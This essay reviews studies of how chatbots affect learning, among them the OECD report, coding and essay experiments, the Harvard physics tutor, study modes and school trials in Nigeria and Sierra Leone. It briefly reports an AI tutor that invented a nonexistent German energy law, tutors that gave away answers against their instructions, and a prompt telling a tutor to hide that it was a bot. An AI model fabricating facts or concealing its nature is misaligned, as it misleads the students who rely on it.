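### What chapter 2 of the OECD report argues

In the second chapter of the OECD report, Dragan Gašević and Lixiang Yan make the experiment part of a larger argument. They distinguish what a person can do with AI from what the same person can do alone, and want schools to develop both. They worry about a "mirage of false mastery", in which good AI-assisted work hides a student's weak skills from the teacher and perhaps from the student.

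Their best evidence for the mirage is a randomised trial by Darvishi and colleagues, in which about 1,600 students commented on each other's work. An AI tool improved their comments, but the improvement did not last once the researchers took the tool away. The trial is stronger evidence than the essay experiment in one important respect, which is that students had to do the same kind of task again without help.

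Some of the other evidence in the chapter is less relevant. Gašević and Yan cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two would have done alone. The review measured the quality of joint work, especially decisions, so it is little help in judging whether anyone learned. They also cite a survey of nearly 500 university students in which heavier ChatGPT use was associated with more procrastination, self-reported memory loss and poorer academic performance. But students in the survey also used ChatGPT more when they had heavy workloads and little time, and overworked students might procrastinate and forget things even without a chatbot.

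The chapter also overstates the results of the essay experiment, which Gašević co-authored. It says that students using ChatGPT were less likely to engage in "self-monitoring and reflection", although they monitored their work no less than students working alone. Later, Gašević and Yan cite the experiment as evidence against "answer-giving" chatbots, but the researchers had configured this one to give advice. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of experiments on AI and skills, also incorrectly reports that self-monitoring fell.

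Gašević and Yan also see benefits from AI in teaching. They describe VizChat, a chatbot that Yan helped develop to explain charts of learning data. One version asked users guiding questions instead of waiting for theirs, and people who used it understood the charts better, even after losing access to it. The chapter also credits AI feedback with making students' assessments of their own writing more accurate. This probably refers to the checklist group in the essay experiment, since Fan's slides report the same result for that group. If so, the same experiment led to both a warning about AI and an example of AI improving metacognition.

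Their main proposal for schools is to assess how students work as well as what they hand in. In an example from medical education, students question a simulated patient and then write a diagnosis. The system analyses the conversation and the student's clicks alongside the answer, and the record of the conversation predicted performance better than any other single source of data. Teachers could use this to spot a correct diagnosis reached by luck or copying. As in the essay study, however, the system can count only the behaviour its designers decided to code, and students who know the rules can adjust their clicks to suit them.

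The chapter recommends that researchers test students after a delay, test whether learning transfers to new problems, and follow students for longer. The essay experiment included a transfer test, but students took all the final tests within a day.

### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

At the end of January 2026, days after the OECD published its report, Shen and Tamkin (2026) released *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an experiment that tested offloading more directly. They asked 52 programmers to learn Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) that lets a program in the Python language do several things at once. Judy Hanwen Shen did the work on a fellowship at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Alex Tamkin works there. Their finding was unfavorable to an AI company's business, which makes it easier to trust.

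None of the programmers had used Trio before. They had 35 minutes for two tasks, including writing a timer that printed each passing second while other parts of the program kept running. Everyone could read the instructions and search the web. Half, chosen at random, also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could see their code and write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, which tested whether they understood Trio's main ideas and could read and find errors in code that used it.

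The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. Shen and Tamkin describe the gap as 17%, but they also give it as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15%. Either figure makes the effect larger than the one in Türkiye, where the 17% gap was a share of the comparison group's average mark. By that measure, the programmers with AI scored about a quarter lower. The gap was 0.74 standard deviations, although with so few people the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3.

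The programmers gained little from using AI. Those with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. All of them completed the second task, while four of the 26 without AI ran out of time.

The experiment also gives some support to the idea that people learn from their mistakes. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for those with AI. Many of the additional errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so fixing them meant learning something the quiz tested. The gap in scores was widest on the questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this part of the analysis in advance, so the evidence is only suggestive.

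They then watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the people who had AI by how they used it.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly find errors or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
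| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The people who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the group without AI and took slightly less time. Those who kept asking the assistant to find or fix their errors scored lowest. "Laziness" is an odd word for what went wrong, because they worked longer than anyone else, though they left the diagnosis to the assistant. Typing out the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference to quiz scores.

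The table cannot show that asking better questions causes people to learn more, because the programmers chose how to use the assistant. The more capable or curious ones may have asked about concepts and would have done well anyway. Anthropic says in its summary that the analysis does not establish a causal link. Each row also covers only two to seven people, so one unusual person could change an average considerably.

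The main result is firmer because participants were randomly assigned to use AI or not, but it also has limits. The quiz came right after the tasks. The researchers told everyone to work as fast as possible and paid a flat fee of $150, so the programmers had less reason to learn Trio than they would in a job that required it. Anthropic describes them as mostly junior, yet more than half had at least seven years of coding experience. The study also used a chat assistant, while programmers now have agents that can complete a whole task on their own. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further because they leave the user even less to do.

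Later trials have given mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a supervised experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later test taken without it by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. The paper also covers a set of trials with 1,222 people, in which AI help improved the work at hand but lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. The people who benefited in the first experiment had mainly asked for explanations, while the harm in the set of trials fell mostly on people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. People again chose how to use the AI, so these comparisons have the same weakness as the programmers' table.

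Students can hand work to a chatbot and still think about it. *Coordination Regimes in Student–GenAI Interaction* analyzes 2,243 turns of conversation between 136 undergraduates and a chatbot. High achievers also delegated work, but they tended to check what the chatbot gave them.

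## What people remember after writing or researching with a chatbot

The second best-known study behind the OECD's warning, after the Turkish trial, recorded students' brain activity while they wrote essays. The OECD uses it to support its concern about offloading and to suggest that students should do some of their own thinking before they turn to a chatbot.

### The Boston experiment

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) divided university students into three groups to write essays. One group used ChatGPT as its only source, one could search Google without AI-generated answers, and one had no tools. The MIT Media Lab team recruited 60 students aged 18 to 39 from five universities around Boston, according to Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*. The students had 20 minutes per essay to answer questions from American college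 entrance tests, such as whether we should always think before we speak.

The published results cover 54 students, 18 in each group. Each wrote three essays under the same condition, in separate sessions. Only 18 students did a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote alone and those who had written alone got ChatGPT. About nine people switched in each direction, and all 18 wrote on a topic they had already written about. The study lasted four months.

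After each essay the researchers interviewed the students about it, and human teachers and an AI judge marked the essays.

### Who could quote their own essay

The clearest result came from the first round of interviews, in which 15 of the 18 students who had used ChatGPT had difficulty quoting anything from the essay they had just written, compared with 2 of the 18 in each of the other groups. The groups were small, but a gap that wide is very unlikely to be due to chance.

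The OECD slightly misreports this result. It says that 12% of the ChatGPT group could quote something, against 89% in the other two groups. The 89% is right (16 of 18), but the paper's count for ChatGPT users is 3 of 18, or 17%. No count out of 18 gives 12%, since two students would be 11%. The OECD also describes the result as exact recall, although none of the ChatGPT users quoted their essay correctly in that session.

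A bigger omission is that the OECD gives only the first session's result. By the third session, 12 of the 18 ChatGPT users could quote correctly from their essays. They knew by then that they would be asked to, so part of the original gap was probably due to students not trying to remember what they had written. Over the same period they relied on the chatbot more, and by the end they were often copying and pasting, according to TIME. If students can copy more and still quote better, quoting is a poor measure of how much thought went into an essay.

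Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* that reciting one sentence shows little about whether a student understood the argument, and that a chatbot's sentences may be more complicated and so harder to memorise. Kosmyna's team asked students about their arguments, which would have been a better measure, but Stanković and colleagues point out that the team's paper gives no results for that question. The OECD nevertheless says that ChatGPT users were less able to summarise their essay's viewpoint.

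ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays, and students who wrote alone felt the most. These feelings may just be accurate, since someone who pasted in half an essay is right to think that it is only partly theirs.

Within each group, the essays resembled one another in their phrasing, their topics and the people and places they named. The OECD reports that the ChatGPT essays were more alike than the others. This fits a British experiment it also cites, in which people who got story ideas from AI wrote better stories that were more similar to each other. But some of the Boston comparisons for single essay topics used only two to four essays per group, too few to establish a pattern.

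### What the brain recordings can show

The students wore electroencephalography (EEG) caps, whose electrodes pick up tiny voltage changes at the scalp when large numbers of brain cells are active together. EEG can time these changes to within thousandths of a second, but it is poor at locating their source because the skull blurs the signal and each electrode receives a mixture from a wide area. It also picks up eye and muscle movements, which researchers must filter out. EEG cannot show what someone is thinking or whether they will remember it a week later.

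Kosmyna's team measured connectivity, or how closely the signals at two electrodes are statistically linked. It was strongest and most widespread in students who wrote without tools, weaker in those who used Google and weakest in those who used ChatGPT.

The ChatGPT users may well have been thinking less, but the recordings don't prove it. Kosmyna told Scientific American that more connectivity isn't necessarily better, because it can mean that someone is deeply engaged, thinking inefficiently or overwhelmed by the task. The groups were also doing different things, and composing sentences for 20 minutes should produce a different recording from reading and pasting them, whether or not either activity leaves a person worse off afterwards. Like a homework mark, the recordings measure what happened while the help was available.

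The statistics are also hard to check. The 32 electrodes form 992 directed pairs (32 × 31), and at the usual 5% threshold about 50 of them would appear to differ between two identical groups by chance. Kosmyna and colleagues write that they corrected for this where they made multiple comparisons, but Stanković and colleagues could not establish how the team did so, or how it chose which of up to 1,000 tests to run.

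Stanković and colleagues also object to how the paper uses its counts of "significant connections". A connection counted as significant if it was stronger in one group than in another, so the counts don't measure overall brain activity. The groups also didn't rank in the same order in every frequency band. ChatGPT users had stronger connectivity than Google users in some bands, and Stanković and colleagues read the beta-band results as showing more significant connections in ChatGPT users than in the students writing alone.

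*The Cognitive Debt of Digging Through Preprints*, from the newsletter thebsdetector, describes a Twitter thread that claimed a 47% reduction in brain connectivity and got about 17 million impressions in a day. The experiment can't support such a precise estimate of harm, for the reasons above.

### "Cognitive debt" and the authors' reply

Stanković and colleagues calculate that a study of this design would need about 159 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. For the more usual 80% chance, it would need about 100, still nearly twice as many as took part.

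In a friendly comment, they praise the dataset and accept that the results could reflect reduced mental engagement during the task. But they object that the paper draws conclusions about learning from what look like differences in attention.

Rasmussen, in *Your Brain on ChatGPT: Myth or Mechanism?*, objects that "cognitive debt" is not an established scientific term and makes the effect sound bad before anyone has looked at the data. The metaphor comes from software development, where Ward Cunningham used "debt" in 1992 for the future work created by releasing immature code quickly. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) lists several meanings that "cognitive debt" has picked up since, including a decline in one person's skills and a team's loss of shared understanding of a program.

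Demonstrating "cognitive debt" requires testing people later, without the tool, and only the fourth session came close to that. The Google users' results also count against the idea. If handing work to a tool builds up debt, these students should have shown some, but they could quote their essays as well as students who had used no tool. Kosmyna and colleagues could reasonably answer that a search engine leaves the writing to the student, but then the problem is having the text written for you rather than using tools in general.

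Kosmyna's team does not appear to have replied to Stanković and colleagues. The closest thing to a reply is an earlier web page by Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025), *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*. They ask journalists not to write that chatbots make people "dumber", and to avoid the terms "brain scans", "harm" and "damage". They also say that the paper lists its limitations and had only begun peer review, and that they want other teams to try different tasks and populations.

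This is sensible, but the paper contributed to the reaction. Its abstract states that ChatGPT users "consistently underperformed at neural, linguistic, and behavioral levels", and Kovanovic and Marrone (2025) quote the paper as warning of a "likely decrease in learning skills". Kosmyna also told the press she feared that policymakers would introduce a "GPT kindergarten" (*MIT Study Finds ChatGPT Can Harm Critical Thinking Over Time*, 2025) and spoke of the risk to developing brains, although everyone in the experiment was 18 or older.

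### Should students think first and use AI afterwards?

In the fourth session, students who switched from writing unaided to using ChatGPT had better recall and more activity in several brain areas, according to the paper's abstract. Those who switched the other way had weaker connectivity in two frequency bands. The OECD infers from these results that "initial cognitive activation is crucial before using GenAI".

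The two groups differed in more than the order in which they used their tools. One group was using ChatGPT when measured and the other was not, but a fair test of order would have everyone do the same thing at the end. The former ChatGPT users were also writing alone for the first time in the experiment, while the people they fell short of had done so from the beginning. And because nobody returned to an old topic with their old tool, the effect of switching tools can't be separated from the effect of repeating a topic. Adam Green, a neuroscientist at Georgetown University, raised the issue of repeated topics with Scientific American and said the rise in connectivity among students who switched to ChatGPT was the opposite of what one might expect.

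Stanković and colleagues found that the paper contradicts itself on recall. In the results section, the students who had moved from ChatGPT to writing alone quoted more accurately, but in the discussion the other group did. The OECD repeats the second version without mentioning the first.

Other studies in the OECD's chapter don't fit the rule either. In the essay-revision experiment by Fan and colleagues, every student wrote a full draft before getting the chatbot, as the OECD recommends, yet the OECD cites the result as an example of better work without more learning. In the British story experiment, people got the AI's ideas first and then wrote by themselves. Their stories were better for it, though story quality is a measure of task performance rather than learning.

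This experiment gives almost no support for asking students to think before they use a chatbot, and calling the practice "crucial" is far too strong. It may still be good teaching, and a teacher loses little by asking for a rough plan before students open their laptops. A proper test would randomly assign classes to draft first or to consult the chatbot first, then have all of them write without it some weeks later.

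### Learning from a summary or from web links

Students also use chatbots to find things out, and the evidence on this use is better. In *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), marketing researchers Shiri Melumad of the University of Pennsylvania and Jin Ho Yun of New Mexico State University reported seven experiments with 10,462 participants.

In the basic design, participants learned about a practical topic, such as how to plant a vegetable garden, either from a chatbot or through an ordinary web search. They could use their tool as they liked. They then wrote advice on the topic for a friend. The first experiment had 1,104 participants, according to PsyPost.

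The researchers measured depth of knowledge by asking participants how much they felt they had learned, analysing the text of their advice with software, and having other people judge it. Chatbot users reported shallower knowledge and wrote sparser, less original advice. In one experiment, 1,501 readers rated the advice without knowing where it came from. According to infoDOCKET (2025), they found the advice based on chatbot answers less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

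Melumad and Yun tested whether people learned less from a chatbot because it gave them fewer or worse facts. They gave everyone the same information, as a single summary for some and as a set of web links for others, and the people who read the summary still came away with shallower knowledge. The difference also held when everyone used Google, with some participants getting its AI Overview (the summary it places above its search results) and others the standard links, according to *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (Melumad, 2025).

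Yun said in an NMSU news release that this happens because searching makes people ask questions, compare sources and put the answer together, while a summary does all of that for them. Adding links to the summary did not solve the problem. In an experiment with about 800 people, only about one in four clicked on a link, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it's shallow*.

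The experiment with identical facts is the most useful of the set because it separates the form of the information from its content, which the Boston study could not do. Its weakness is its outcome measure, advice to an imaginary friend, which depends on effort as well as knowledge. Someone who has just read a tidy summary may write only a few lines because that seems enough. Participants were also paid regardless of the quality of their advice, and may not have cared much about the topics. A student preparing for an exam might read the same summary more carefully.

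Self-reports are a poor substitute for a test. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes a study in which undergraduates using ChatGPT reported more engagement than before but did worse on a test than students using traditional methods. The Turkish pupils did not notice that they had learned less either. Melumad and Yun's participants did notice a difference, which is encouraging, but a quiz a week later would have been better evidence.

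### Memory in adults and in schoolchildren

Both sets of experiments suggest that people learn less from text a chatbot has put together than from material they have assembled themselves. Web search did well in both. An earlier experiment described in *More polished, not necessarily more learned* also supports this. People who did online research with ChatGPT found it less mentally demanding, and those who used a search engine went into more depth.

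Search engines may also weaken people's memory of what they look up. Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn’t ‘making us stupid’* cites the "Google effect", which researchers described in 2011. People who expect to have internet access tend to remember how to find information better than the information itself. Web search might look less impressive compared with a textbook and no phone than it does compared with a chatbot.

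Neither team measured lasting memory of a school subject. The Boston students answered questions within an hour of writing, and Melumad and Yun's participants wrote their advice soon after reading. Neither team tested schoolchildren, for whom a chatbot could turn out better or worse than it did for adults. A 13-year-old who knows little about photosynthesis has less to connect a summary to, and may forget it faster than an adult would. But many 13-year-olds find it hard to choose between sources and read texts written for adults, so a clear summary might teach them more than six web pages they only half understand.

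## The Harvard physics tutor and what makes a chatbot educational

The OECD's main counterexample to these studies is an experiment in an introductory physics course at Harvard, where students learned more from a chatbot at home than from a lesson in class. Gregory Kestin, who taught the course, and his colleague Kelly Miller led the experiment in the autumn of 2023 and published it in the journal *Scientific Reports* in 2025 as *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*.

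### Two lessons taught two ways

The course, Physical Sciences 2, teaches physics to life sciences students. Kestin uses active learning instead of traditional lectures. His students first work on problems with their classmates while he gives feedback, and the explanations come after they have struggled a little. Miller considered the course "very, very well taught" already, so the chatbot was compared with stronger teaching than an ordinary lecture.

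The experiment involved 194 students in two groups, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024). In the first week, one group went to class while the other did a parallel lesson at home with the chatbot. The next week they swapped. One lesson was on surface tension and the other on fluid flow, and students took a short test before and after each. With this crossover design, if one group had stronger physics students, they would raise the chatbot's results one week and the class's results the next.

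Students averaged 4.4 on the test after a chatbot lesson and 3.6 after a class. They gained about twice as much from the chatbot as from the class, which implies that they started at around 2.8. Students did better with the chatbot on both topics. They also spent less time on the chatbot lessons and said they felt more engaged and motivated.

The OECD reports the size of the effect inconsistently. Its overview chapter gives 0.63 standard deviations, which would put the typical chatbot student above about 74% of the students taught in class. Chapter 3 gives a range of 0.73 to 1.3 and doesn't explain the difference. Even 0.63 is large for a single lesson. The overview also lists 316 participants, but that is probably the number of tests, since each student could take one after each lesson.

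### How the tutor worked

The tutor, PS2 Pal, ran on GPT-4, like both chatbots in the Turkish trial. Students saw a list of activities beside a chat window and worked on the same problems as the class. Kestin's team gave the model the correct solutions in advance, along with the feedback notes he planned to use in class, Jill Barshay reported in KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time*. They also instructed it to:

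- keep its replies to a few sentences, because ChatGPT tends to be long-winded
- give away one step at a time, and never the full solution in a single message
- encourage students to try the problem themselves before it revealed the answer.

PS2 Pal could give answers, but not immediately or all at once. GPT Tutor in Türkiye never gave the full solution, yet its users did no better in the exam than pupils who used a textbook. Withholding answers is not enough to make a chatbot teach well.

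Kestin told KQED that his tutor succeeded where others with answer keys had failed because his team built good teaching practice into it. That may be right, but the Turkish pupils were also reviewing topics their teachers had already covered, while the Harvard students were studying theirs properly for the first time. Kestin thinks AI is best at introducing new material, because that takes little knowledge of the individual student.

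### What else differed between home and class

The OECD writes that the teaching practices were the same in both conditions and "only the delivery differed", but the delivery differed in several ways. Students at home worked alone instead of in groups, went at their own pace and could get a reply whenever they asked a question. Kestin and Miller believe the benefit came from the pacing and the personal feedback. Miller said that in class, students with a strong background can get bored while others struggle.

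If pacing was the main reason, a good workbook with step-by-step solutions might have produced much of the same gain. No group used one, so the experiment can't separate the chatbot's effect from that of studying alone with well-prepared material. Chapter 3 of the OECD report nevertheless credits "hyper-personalisation", meaning that the AI dealt with each student's misconceptions. Kestin, however, told KQED that current AI isn't good at anything that requires knowing a lot about a person.

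Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, point out that when students choose how long to work, the result combines the effects of the tool and of study time. This probably doesn't inflate the Harvard tutor's results, because its users spent less time on average, although anyone who needed longer could take it.

The more serious limits also apply to the Turkish trial. Students took each test straight after the lesson, so the experiment doesn't show whether the lead lasted until the end of the course. Two lessons are too few to tell whether students would still find the chatbot engaging in week ten. Harvard students are also a highly selected group.

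The students also had to use the tutor in scheduled sessions supervised over Zoom. Barshay doubted that even highly motivated students would use it regularly on their own. When Kestin tried it as a homework assistant, it seemed to help with basic problems but not advanced ones.

The experiment is good evidence that a carefully prepared chatbot can introduce able students to a topic at least as well as a good class can. Kestin would assign it before class, as professors assign reading, so that students with weaker backgrounds arrive less far behind. He doesn't want it to replace his classes. Acting on the early results, Harvard's teaching centre was preparing by September 2024 to pilot similar chatbots in a handful of large introductory courses.

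### Four ways to make a chatbot teach

Kestin wrote instructions into the prompt. This is the easiest way to turn a general-purpose chatbot into an educational one, and a teacher can do it without access to the model itself. But models do not follow instructions perfectly. *TeachLM* (2025), a paper on training a tutoring model, describes an earlier attempt called PolyPilot, which used GPT-4 to guide students through long projects. The prompts grew to between 500 and 1,000 words, and GPT-4 could not follow all the instructions in them. Shorter prompts for smaller stages worked better, but the developers still added human tutors to check students' progress.

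Newer models follow instructions more reliably, though they still sometimes give away answers. *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026) examined an AI tutor's last reply in 379 conversations with cybersecurity students. The tutor's developers had told it to be Socratic, leading students to the answer with questions, but it gave away the solution in 14.5% of the conversations. Similar questions sometimes got a hint and sometimes the solution, apparently by chance.

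Developers can also train the model further, on examples of good teaching or by rewarding good replies. Google did this with LearnLM, a family of models for learning. A good reply is hard to define, however. *PEARL* (2026), which trains Socratic tutors with rewards, defines when a hint becomes a leaked answer. It allows open questions and general strategies. A full leak gives the answer, or the decisive step, before the student has had a fair chance to reason. A partial leak is a hint so specific that the student only has to check it.

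*TeachLM* argues that further training is necessary because no prompt could list everything a good tutor does. Its developers have a stake in that conclusion, since they are building a trained tutor. The Harvard result suggests that a prompt can be enough for one well-prepared lesson.

A third method is retrieval, in which the software searches the textbook or course notes for passages relevant to a student's question and adds them to the prompt. This makes the model more likely to use the course's definitions and less likely to invent facts, but it doesn't stop the model from giving students the answer.

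Finally, a tutor can keep a record of what the student knows, as adaptive learning software did long before generative AI. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reproduces the prompt from a trial on the mathematics platform Eedi in British classrooms. Before each reply, Eedi filled blanks in the prompt with the pupil's first name, current activity, diagnosed misconception and predicted performance. The model had instructions to address the misconception and not to give the answer.

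The Eedi prompt also instructed the model not to let pupils know it was a bot. Chapter 3 of the OECD report calls it an ethical imperative to label an AI tutor as AI.

### The Socratic Playground

Chapter 3, by Yuheng Li and Xiangen Hu of the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, is mostly about the Socratic Playground, a prototype that one of them developed. It runs on GPT-4 and combines detailed instructions with a record of the student's progress. In the pilot, people used it for help with writing argumentative essays.

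The prompt has separate sections for opening the conversation, following up and giving feedback, each with guidance on what kind of question to ask. The system keeps two lists for each task, one of the points a good answer should include, called expectations, and one of common misconceptions. It compares every reply with both lists to choose the next question. The idea comes from AutoTutor, an older tutor with scripted dialogue. AutoTutor's designers had to anticipate what students might write, while GPT-4 can respond to wording nobody foresaw.

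Suppose Omar, a 13-year-old in Madrid, has to explain why summer is warmer than winter. He writes that the Earth is closer to the Sun in summer. A general-purpose chatbot would normally correct him by explaining that the Earth's axis is tilted, so his half of the planet gets more direct sunlight and longer days in summer. Omar can copy that down without understanding why his own idea was wrong.

A tutor built like the Socratic Playground would list tilt as an expectation and distance as a misconception. It might ask, "When it's summer in Spain, what season is it in Argentina?" Omar says winter. The tutor then asks whether Argentina is much further from the Sun than Spain at that moment. Omar now has to reject his own explanation and look for a better one. If the tutor had asked whether the cause was distance or tilt, he could have picked tilt without thinking. That question would be a partial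 leak by *PEARL*'s definition.

The Playground also adjusts how much help it gives. A student who is stuck gets a smaller task, such as naming one reason for their position, while a confident student might get a counterargument to answer. Students can ask for a simpler explanation or say they want to try alone.

This is a sensible design, but there is almost no evidence yet that it improves learning. About 20 adults, mostly teachers and other professionals, tried it in a pilot. Most agreed that its questions helped them think more critically, and their replies used more varied words and more complex sentences as the conversation went on. Li and Hu treat this as a sign of richer thinking, although people also write longer sentences when someone keeps asking them to explain. They also report that university students' essays improved between the first draft and the last, but there was no comparison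 group. Under the OECD's distinction, this improvement counts as task performance because the students had the tutor's help.

Li and Hu openly report the tutor's problems. Some replies took 5 to 10 seconds. In one session the tutor "reminded" a user of a German energy law that does not exist, and withdrew the claim only when the user questioned it. A schoolchild might well have included the law in the essay. The tutor also kept repeating its position when a participant disagreed, until the developers changed its instructions.

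### Why the label proves little

When the OECD discusses GPT Tutor, it questions whether a chatbot described as educational really is. It says an effective learning tool should improve learning and "not merely practice performance".

Li and Hu propose evaluations that would make the label meaningful. Like Gašević and Yan, they want delayed tests and longer follow-up, partly to see whether the novelty wears off. They also want researchers to compare the full tool with versions that lack particular features. The Harvard experiment, the clearest success the OECD cites, did not include any of these measures.

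The OECD report is inconsistent about Khanmigo. According to chapter 2, there is no known published evaluation, but chapter 3 mentions trials that found no significant difference in short-term test scores between Khanmigo and ordinary web search. Either way, the report gives schools little reason to buy Khanmigo to raise test scores.

A chatbot that isn't labelled educational can also help people learn. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, the undergraduates who learned more with AI had access to ordinary ChatGPT, not a version configured for teaching. A week later their group was still ahead by 0.21 standard deviations, according to the October 2026 version of the paper. That follow-up is a better test of lasting learning than the Harvard experiment had.

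Contractor and Reyes classified only 9% of the AI users as having the AI do their work for them, and the gains faded in that group. An educational design probably matters most for students like these, who would otherwise ask for the finished essay.

### Study modes and how to leave them

In 2025, the three big chatbot companies added tutoring modes. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude for Education* (2025) announced Learning mode for universities on 2 April. OpenAI added study mode to ChatGPT on 29 July, and Google added Guided Learning to Gemini on 6 August. Later that month, Anthropic opened Learning mode to everyone, according to Engadget's *Anthropic brings Claude's learning mode to regular users and devs*. All three modes respond to a question with questions, hints and smaller steps, while the ordinary chatbots would simply answer it.

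OpenAI and Google built their tutoring modes differently. OpenAI's study mode ran on instructions written with teachers and other specialists. In *Introducing study mode* (2025), OpenAI accepted that this would cause "some inconsistent behavior and mistakes", and said it planned to train the behaviour into its models later. Google used LearnLM for Guided Learning. Heymans (2025) writes in *Guided Learning in Gemini* that the company had found better prompting was not enough.

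A student can leave any of these modes in seconds. In ChatGPT on a computer, this means pressing backspace once next to the word "Study" in the message box. Gemini has a switch, and Claude has a menu of styles. Ana, the invented pupil who pasted her hard equations into a chatbot, is the kind of student who could gain most from a study mode but also has the most reason to turn it off.

OpenAI has since added some ways to keep students in study mode. As of October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, some universities and schools with ChatGPT Edu can make study mode compulsory in regular chats. Parents with a linked account can set "Study hours", during which a teenager's new chats open in study mode. Neither setting covers custom chatbots or Projects (folders of related chats), and Study hours do not affect existing chats, so a teenager can avoid study mode by continuing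 an old one. OpenAI also warns that study mode sometimes gives a direct answer.

Applying the results of tutoring experiments to study modes is risky because the students who used GPT Tutor in Türkiye and PS2 Pal at Harvard were supervised and had been assigned a tutoring chatbot. A student at home can choose each time whether to be tutored or just get the answer.

The teaching in the early versions was also uneven. The *TeachLM* team tried all three modes in 2025 on topics including quadratic equations, Latin and black holes. The chatbots spent almost no time finding out what the student already knew, relied on multiple-choice questions and wrote too much. ChatGPT still gave away answers with little prompting. When a student was confused, Gemini and Claude rephrased the problem but made little effort to find out what was confusing. The tests were informal, the team had a rival product, and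 all three companies have since replaced the models it tested.

Independent evidence on whether study modes improve learning is scarce. In October 2025, *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* noted that nobody had yet systematically evaluated study modes in live classrooms. OpenAI has since run its own randomised trial with more than 300 college students preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. OpenAI's *Understanding AI and learning outcomes* described the early results as encouraging while the analysis was still under way.

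In the trial, students with study mode scored about 15% higher than the comparison group in microeconomics, according to TechDefused's *OpenAI launches framework to track how AI affects student learning over time*, but the neuroscience students showed no such gain. Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* also expresses scepticism about the new measures that OpenAI announced alongside the trial. OpenAI developed them with the University of Tartu and a Stanford research group to track learning over time. The field badly needs such measures, but OpenAI should expect suspicion when it helps design the test for its own product.

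A bigger problem is that the comparison group used online resources without AI. Most students already have ordinary ChatGPT, so the trial does not show whether they would learn more by switching study mode on. A more useful trial would give every student ChatGPT, turn study mode on by default for half of them with the option to switch it off, and test everyone without AI some weeks later.

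## AI tutors in ordinary schools and courses

In the Turkish and Harvard trials, researchers planned a few sessions in detail and tested students straight afterwards. Four other randomised trials lasted from six weeks to two school years and left much more to ordinary teachers and students. Students who got AI learned more than the comparison group in Nigeria and Sierra Leone, and slightly more in Tennessee. At the University of Maryland, students who got AI received lower grades than the comparison group. Only the Nigerian results came out in time for the OECD to use.

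### After-school English in Nigeria

In mid-2024, about 800 first-year senior secondary students from nine public schools in Edo State, southern Nigeria, attended after-school English classes for six weeks. They worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4. In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, World Bank researchers De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) compared these students with others they had randomly assigned to get no programme.

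According to ICTworks, a website about technology in international development, the teachers opened each session with a suggested prompt, offered guidance and further prompts while the students worked, and finished with a short reflection exercise.

Students took the final test on paper, without Copilot. Those in the programme scored 0.31 standard deviations higher overall, but the test covered AI and digital skills as well as English. Using Copilot for six weeks should itself teach students about AI, so the overall figure overstates the programme's benefit. The gain in English alone was 0.23 standard deviations.

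The bigger problem is the comparison group. Extra English classes should improve students' English with or without a chatbot. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) puts the average gain from human tutoring at roughly 0.3 standard deviations. Much of that tutoring is more intensive than an after-school class, but the extra time with a teacher plausibly produced a good part of the Nigerian gain. To test this, the researchers would have needed a third group with the same teachers and hours, but a textbook instead of a chatbot.

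De Simone and colleagues conclude that AI tutoring can have "transformative impacts" in poor school systems if people design and use it properly. They have good evidence that the whole programme worked, which may be all that an education ministry needs to know before paying for it. The trial also shows that a general-purpose chatbot need not hinder learning when a teacher guides its use, but it is unknown how much Copilot contributed.

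### Gemini in Sierra Leone

The trial in Sierra Leone mostly avoids this problem because students used AI during their normal mathematics lessons. It ran from October to December 2025 and covered 1,763 students in 48 classes at 12 government-supported junior secondary schools in Port Loko District. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose half the classes to use Guided Learning, the tutoring mode of Google's Gemini. The other classes had their usual lessons.

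Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes lessons in which the chatbot had a limited role. The teacher introduced the topic, and students then worked on it in pairs with one device, one typing while the other took notes and helped think through the questions. The class discussed what they had learned before the teacher summed up. Teachers planned the lessons and wrote the prompts that students typed to get started. The accounts allowed only Guided Learning, so students couldn't switch to ordinary Gemini for a quick answer, as they could at home.

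All the teachers had the same day of training before they knew which classes would get Gemini, and many taught both classes with Gemini and classes without it. Differences in training therefore can't explain the result, and differences between teachers are unlikely to explain it.

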